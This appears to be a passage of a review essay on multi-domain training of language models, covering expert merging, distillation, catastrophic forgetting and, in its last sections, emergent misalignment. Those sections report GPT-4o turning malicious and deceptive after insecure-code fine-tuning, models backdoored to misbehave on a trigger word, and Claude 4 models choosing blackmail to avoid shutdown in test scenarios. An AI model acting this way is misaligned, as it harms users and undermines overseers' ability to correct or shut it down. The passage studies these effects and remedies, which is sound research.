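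Their remedy applies PCGrad separately within each module, such as the attention block of a single layer. Suppose a model has two modules, and the dot product of two domains' gradients is +3 in the first, where they agree, and −2 in the second, where they conflict. The total is +1, so ordinary PCGrad changes nothing, while the modular version corrects only the second module's gradients. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks.

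| Model and training domains | Plain mixing | Whole-model surgery | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: mathematics, chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen: mathematics, chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama: mathematics, chat, instructions | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two domains, the method from 2020 already gives nearly all of the improvement, and working module by module adds less than a point, though it adds more with three. Qwen's average rose by 4.5 points, but about 3 of those came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Its average in mathematics rose by only 1.1 points, and Llama's fell slightly. Given what happened with the earlier methods, it would be sensible to wait for someone to try harder with plain mixing before concluding that language models need gradient surgery.

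In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) looked at where the interference happens. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing.

A single comparison of gradients across the whole model wouldn't have predicted this. During training on all four domains together, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost at right angles overall, so they neither helped nor hindered each other. But they conflicted steadily in some modules and agreed in others. Training in each domain also changed mostly different neurons, but mathematics and question answering relied on many of the same neurons when the model was answering, so a change made for one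 could still interfere with the other.

To test this, Ding and colleagues undid part of the question-answering stage without retraining. They selected neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot during question-answering training, and had been pushed in opposing directions by the two domains. Restoring 1.3% of the network selected this way recovered 20% of the lost accuracy in mathematics, while restoring a random 1.3% recovered none. A larger selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. So a fairly small part of the network accounts for much of the lost accuracy.

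A short extra round of mathematics at the end of the sequence worked better still.

| Domain | Its own specialist | All four together | In sequence | In sequence, then more mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.8 | 64.8 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| Code | 52.7 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| Question answering | 63.3 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Creative writing | 86.2 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Average | 67.3 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 66.4 |

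Training on everything together scored 1.6 points lower on average than the four specialists, and the extra mathematics recovered about half of that. A fairer comparison for the last column is a model that went through the same sequence and then had a short extra round in all four domains. It averaged 65.8, so choosing the damaged domain instead added about 0.6 points. Ding and colleagues trained each model only once and warn against reading much into small differences. The 8.8-point fall in mathematics is far too large for this to be a concern, but the ranking of the remedies is uncertain.

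### Running out of room

Better training steps can't help if a model is too small for everything it has to learn. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) added languages while keeping the model the same size. At first this helped languages with little text of their own, but as they added more, overall performance fell. A larger model eased the problem. The small versions of FLAN, which instruction tuning made worse at new tasks, may have run into the same limit.

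The size of a model and the cost of running it no longer have to rise together. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a language model with 229.9 billion parameters that uses only 9.8 billion of them, about 4%, for each piece of text it processes. Each layer has 256 small subnetworks, and the model learns which eight to use each time. A model of this kind has room for many domains without a matching rise in computation, although a developer still has to store all of it. (The usual name for the subnetworks is "experts", but nobody assigns them a domain, and they have nothing to do with the experts described next.)

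### One expert per domain, then one model

Developers can also postpone the conflict by training a separate copy of the model for each domain and combining the copies afterwards. DeepSeek and Xiaomi both use versions of this approach. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary mixed training with two ways of combining the copies. It used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and five domains: mathematics, science, code, following instructions, and agent tasks that use tools.

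Merging works directly on the parameters. If a parameter was 1.0 in the original model, 1.2 in the mathematics expert and 0.9 in the code expert, the changes are +0.2 and −0.1. Wu and colleagues summed the changes from all the experts and added 60% of the total to the original parameter, which gives 1.06 here. Merging takes minutes and needs no training data.

Distillation trains a new copy, the student, to imitate the experts:

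1. The student answers a question from one of the domains.
2. The expert for that domain works out how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the expert's.

The student therefore gets guidance on every word, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it one score for a whole answer. But the student is not rewarded for solving a problem its teacher would have got wrong.

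The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, scores on IFBench (a test of following instructions), and total compute in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). For methods that need the experts, the total includes training them.

| | Average, 4B | Average, 8B | IFBench, 4B | IFBench, 8B | GPU-hours, 4B | GPU-hours, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.0 | 42.0 | 30.3 | 25.9 | – | – |
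| Five experts, each in its own domain | 63.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 5,220 | 4,670 |
| Merged experts | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 5,220 | 4,670 |
| Mixed training | 62.3 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 3,042 | 3,138 |
| Distilled experts | 63.3 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 5,960 | 5,569 |

On average, one model can do nearly as well as five experts, whichever method produces it. Mixed training takes the least compute if the experts don't exist yet. If they do, distilling them takes only 741 or 899 more GPU-hours, and merging them takes almost none.

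The individual domains differ more. At 8 billion parameters, the mixed model beat the mathematics expert by 6.5 and 7.3 points on two sets of contest problems, even though it had trained on a third fewer mathematics problems. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that breadth can improve performance within a single domain, although the mixed run lasted 800 steps and the experts stopped at 300, when they were still improving.

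On instruction following, by contrast, the expert beat the mixed model by 4.9 to 9.2 points on IFBench. Interference probably isn't the main reason, because the two models improved at about the same rate per instruction example. The mixed model had seen only about half as many of these examples as the expert, since they made up just 19% of its training, and training in the other four domains didn't help. A developer could probably close much of the gap by training for longer or by giving instructions a larger share, but the first would cost more and the second would leave less training for other domains.

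Training in one domain sometimes improved an expert's scores in others. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on mathematics raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 46.0 to 52.4, almost matching the science expert's 52.5. Science training was a much weaker substitute for mathematics training. It raised the score on the 2026 contest problems from 14.6 to 19.1, while mathematics training raised it to 39.9. The mathematics expert gained almost nothing in code, and the 4-billion-parameter instruction expert lost 9.8 points on the agent benchmark.

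In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, however, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on six domains much like Guru's and ranked mathematics among the least transferable. Training on mathematics raised simulation scores by 5.0 points, for example, while training on tables raised them by 14.6. The two results are compatible, since mathematics could help with science and not much else. An even mixture of the domains also beat training on any single domain in every domain tested, even the one that the single-domain model was trained on. The single-domain models had only 1,000 problems each, so a specialist with plenty of data might well have done better.

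Wu and colleagues checked whether any of this gave the 4-billion-parameter model new abilities. All three methods of producing a single model improved on the original when each model had one attempt at each contest problem, but the original caught up when each had 32. The training seems to have made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach. The model didn't get worse at recalling facts or reasoning over long documents, two abilities the training hadn't targeted.

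In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used experts and distillation to teach a 27-billion-parameter model to learn from experience across a series of related tasks, such as finding low-cost routes across a map without knowing the costs in advance. They trained one expert in each of three simulated domains, and the distilled student eventually matched all three. The result suggests that distillation can pass on a way of learning as well as skill at a fixed task. They preferred distillation partly because an earlier run that mixed two games had been less stable, but they don't report a mixed run of the larger model for comparison.

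MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the M2 models, mixes reasoning, code, agent tasks and general conversation at every stage of reinforcement learning. It does this because, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, training in one domain risks damaging a model's general abilities, and training in one domain after another lets each stage erode what the model learned in the last. Early stages lean towards reasoning and general tasks, and later ones towards code and agent work, with longer and harder problems.

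Experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues support the objection to training in sequence. The objection is weaker against distillation, where each expert is trained separately from the same original model. MiniMax argues for its own product and gives no figures comparing its method with separate experts. Judging by Wu and colleagues' numbers, the choice between the two depends mostly on cost and on which domains matter most.

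### Narrow stages in a broad system

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues were worried about systems whose whole training was narrow. Developers now deliberately train experts on one domain at a time and get good general systems out of it, but this doesn't contradict the paper, because the experts start from broadly trained models. Wu and colleagues' mathematics expert began as Qwen3, which had already learned from a vast range of text, and the narrow stage adjusted that model only slightly. Ding and colleagues found that training in a single domain left between 77% and 89% of the parameters practically unchanged.

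So a narrow stage can be part of building a broad system, provided that it starts from a broad model and its results end up in a combined one. The suspicion that training on one domain causes poor generalisation therefore can't justify a rule against ever doing it. The suspicion may still be right about a system that has never trained on anything else, because none of these experiments includes one.

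The success of combined models also doesn't show that breadth leads to ability in new domains. The distilled model is good at five things because someone trained an expert in each. The obvious way to add a sixth under this method is to train another expert, as we would expect if ability comes from covering each domain in training.

### When to choose a specialist

A specialist is still the better choice under some conditions:

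- The developers know where the system will work and can collect data there. In MultiQA, training on a test set's own data did far better on average than training on the mixture of other sources.
- Practice in other domains doesn't help with the one that matters, as with following instructions in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Every example from elsewhere then uses up part of the training budget.
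- The model has to be very small, or people know enough about the problem to build that knowledge into the design, as with the puzzle-solving networks CompressARC and TRM.
- A closely related task is available and someone can identify it beforehand. Jang and colleagues' best specialist had trained on such a task, but they chose it by its test scores.
- It is easy to tell which specialist a request needs. A hospital knows whether it is looking at a tissue slide or an X-ray, whereas a question put to a chatbot may involve code, mathematics and a request for a particular format all at once.

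Keeping several specialists has also become easier. A developer can use a technique called LoRA to train a small set of extra parameters, or add-on, for each domain while leaving the original model unchanged. Wu and colleagues' LoRA experts scored within 1.4 points of the fully trained ones on every benchmark. A company can keep one large general model in memory with a separate add-on for each domain, which avoids interference between the domains. But it has to choose the right add-on for each request, and this approach saves memory more than training time.

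## What narrow fine-tuning does to a broadly trained model

Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained model for one job and use the result without merging or distilling it into a general model. The fine-tuned model may have lost some of what it learned from broad training.

### Better on the new data, worse elsewhere

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model to a new dataset. Both add a new final layer, called the head, which turns the model's features into labels. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains every layer. The researchers trained on six datasets and tested on ten others with the same tasks but different pictures.

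| Method | Accuracy on pictures like the training set | Accuracy on different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was about two points more accurate than linear probing on familiar pictures and about seven points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. It fell furthest behind where the new pictures differed most from the training pictures. After training on sketches, the fully fine-tuned model identified 55.5% of photos, paintings and clip art, compared with 79.7% for linear probing. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, where the new pictures closely resemble the old, full fine-tuning did better, with 92.3% against 82.7%.

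A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose pretraining has produced the feature a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with a₁ = a₂ = 1, and the right answer in the new task is 2x₁ + 2x₂. A head that multiplies the feature by 2 is right for every input. But in the new training data, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns the multiplier 2. Full fine-tuning, with a multiplier that starts at 0, changes the multiplier and a₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and a₁ at about 1.60. a₂ stays at 1 because it doesn't affect the training error when x₂ is 0.

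| Method | Multiplier | a₁ | a₂ | Answer when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Answer when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but full fine-tuning gives the wrong answer for the second input. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the multiplier rises towards 1.25 and never gets closer to 2. Kumar and colleagues found a similar result in real networks. Even when they used the unfamiliar pictures to decide when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on them, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

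The example also explains the remedy in the last row of the first table. If linear probing has already set the multiplier to 2, there is no training error left and full fine-tuning changes nothing. On one set of animal photos, probing before fine-tuning made the features move nearly 20 times less. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures is smaller in the real network than in the example. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones.

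The damage came from narrow data combined with the freedom to change every layer, and a different order of training removed it. Linear probing used the same data, so these results don't show that narrow data alone did the damage. Linear probing's advantage depends on good pretrained features, and with a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning could do better on unfamiliar pictures too.

### Forgetting other tasks

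Developers usually keep a language model's output layer when they fine-tune it, which can avoid the problem of a badly chosen new one. But the model can still get worse at tasks outside the new training data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much it forgets seems to depend on whether developers use reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers.

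Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) trained each model on one of three tasks and measured the average change in performance on other tasks, including mathematics and refusing unsafe requests. The supervised models imitated correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives losses in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
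|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning on one narrow task hardly reduced performance on other tasks, except for Llama on instruction following. In a separate comparison, the supervised models imitated their own earlier answers. A lower learning rate reduced their forgetting but kept them from reaching the same score on the new task.

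Chen and colleagues think the difference comes from who writes the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on answers it has just written, so training mostly makes some of its existing answers more likely. Imitating somebody else's answers can change its behaviour much more. When the researchers had a model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, then trained it to imitate the correct ones, it forgot little. Training on answers the model had written only once, before training began, did not prevent forgetting.

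*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a related explanation, that a model forgets more when its answers on the new task move further from its original ones. The paper measures this movement with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In one experiment, a small network had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by answering with any digit of the same kind. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it starts with a 30% chance of answering "4", a 20% chance of answering "8", and a 50% chance of giving an odd digit. Reinforcement learning can raise the chances of "4" and "8" to 60% and 40%, whereas supervised labels might train the network to answer "8" every time. Both methods make every answer correct, but the supervised labels change the network's original probabilities more.

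The size of the change to the network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels to change the network as little as possible, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So supervised training doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But Chen and colleagues found cases where the size of the change didn't predict forgetting, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that it doesn't fully explain forgetting.

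Reinforcement learning seems less safe for a model's general ability when the model goes through several narrow stages of training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests had too little variety or used old datasets, which may have been in the models' pretraining data. They took a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts images and trained it on five recent tasks in turn, from medical questions to financial charts. Its average score on 11 benchmarks of general ability fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning, and to between 50.9 and 53.1 with reinforcement learning, depending on which of three standard methods they used.

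This is a substantial loss, though smaller than the supervised one. It is consistent with the drop in mathematics performance that Ding and colleagues found when they trained a model on four domains in sequence. Luo and colleagues point out that a model's answers on the new task can stay close to its old ones while its answers on older tasks drift, especially if the tasks have little in common. So a small change on the new task reliably indicates little forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar.

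To remedy this, they find the parameters that moved most during each stage and penalise further changes to them in later stages. This raised the average on the 11 benchmarks to 64.3, above the original model's score. Protecting randomly selected parameters hardly improved results on the five training tasks, so the choice of parameters mattered. The score on one test about real-world photos still fell from 68.2 to 49.4. But the higher average suggests that a series of narrow training stages can broaden a model's ability if later stages don't erase what it learned in earlier ones.

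### When a narrow lesson spreads

Narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first described this effect in their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, which they extend in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to new requests more than 80% of the time.

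After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, one answer suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans. Across eight selected questions, it gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker recent models. In other tests, models trained on insecure code were more likely to deceive.

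Three controls make a simple explanation unlikely:

- Models trained in the same way on secure code didn't show the effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The effect is therefore different from a loss of the ability to refuse.
- Models trained on the same insecure code didn't become broadly misaligned when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

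The third control is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the intention the answers seem to reveal. Fine-tuning on sequences full of numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, had a similar effect, and other teams produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

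Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the tests behind these rates may not predict harm in practice. Another language model judged the answers, the researchers selected the questions, and most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic. Misaligned answers were also more common when the researchers asked for answers in a format like the training data, such as a piece of Python code.

Still, the results complicate the GPT-2 paper's suspicion, because training on one task and one domain generalised widely here, though in a way nobody intended. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun also learned something their developers didn't intend, but only within a game. GPT-4o's broad pretraining allowed the effects to spread further, since a network trained only on code couldn't have given advice about marriage. A developer therefore can't assume that a narrow dataset will have narrow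 effects, and tests on the fine-tuning task alone would miss the problem.

### Why a broad trait might fit better than a narrow rule

A model could fit the insecure code by learning a narrow rule, such as "hide security holes in code but behave well otherwise", or by acting more like a malicious character in general. The second change may be easier to make because pretraining text contains many such characters.

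An example with invented numbers shows why this explanation is attractive. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of an honest assistant over a malicious one, and that an honest assistant hides a security hole in 1% of its answers and a malicious one in 80%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 80, so after three examples the odds are about 500 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often and the odds wouldn't change, which matches the third control.

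But by the same arithmetic, the broad trait's higher starting probability isn't enough to explain the result, unless the trait also fits the data about as well as the narrow rule or training doesn't update the probabilities in this way. If the narrow rule starts out 1,000 times less likely than general malice, but predicts a security hole every time while malice predicts one 80% of the time, the rule gains on malice by a factor of 1.25 with each example and overtakes it after 31 of the 6,000 examples.

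There is some evidence that the broad trait fits at least as well as the narrow one. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a secondhand account of later research, the general solution had a lower training error than the narrow one and was more stable when researchers disturbed it slightly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no clearly better-behaved model with a similar or lower training error, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

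Evidence from inside the models also favours a shared trait. Betley and colleagues report that other teams found internal features associated with a "toxic persona". Insecure-code training strengthened these features, and adding or removing such features changed how often models gave misaligned answers. The effect also appeared in a model without the later training that turns a language model into a polite assistant, so the trait doesn't depend on that training.

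The explanation is plausible but incomplete. GPT-4o gave harmful answers only 20% of the time, and the rate depended on the format of the question. If fine-tuning had fully replaced an honest character with a malicious one, the rate should have been far higher and the format should have mattered less. The model may have learned a mixture of the broad trait and the narrow rule, with the trait more likely to appear when a question uses the training format.

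### Whether variety prevents the damage

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep training on some of the old data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained further on a mix of new material, part of the original training data and answers from the unmodified model. A developer who expects others to fine-tune a model can also prepare it beforehand. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models to score well both as they were and after small changes of the kind later fine-tuning might make. This substantially reduced the loss of safe behaviour.

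Mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data can also prevent broad misalignment. In one study that Betley and colleagues summarise, broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. Brief training on good examples afterwards reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a single unrelated domain. Developers still need varied tests, because Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a trigger, such as a certain word.

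A harder problem is making good behaviour generalise to settings that training didn't include. Anthropic faced it when its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents and were about to be shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had been enough for models used mainly for conversation, but not for models that used tools and acted on their own.

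The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
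| Chats advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging, because the training involved no tools and the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. The model trained this way also did better on a wider assessment of its behaviour than those trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

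Chat training can therefore carry over to agent work, but its content matters a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%. The range of dilemmas was the same both times, so variety alone can't explain the lower rate.

Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly in a separate experiment. They took reinforcement-learning environments built around harmful chat requests and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Mixing in these versions made the model improve faster on the agent scenarios. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says this "substantially reduced" misaligned behaviour, but the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". Anthropic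 is also using its own tests to assess its own models.

What a model has learned earlier can determine how it generalises from narrow fine-tuning. Anthropic trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then expressed preferences in unrelated areas, such as art and transport, that matched its own documents. Anthropic reports that the method also helped simple chat training generalise to complex agent tasks. The earlier documents gave the models a reason for the behaviour in the examples, much as a request for insecure code gives an innocent reason for writing it.
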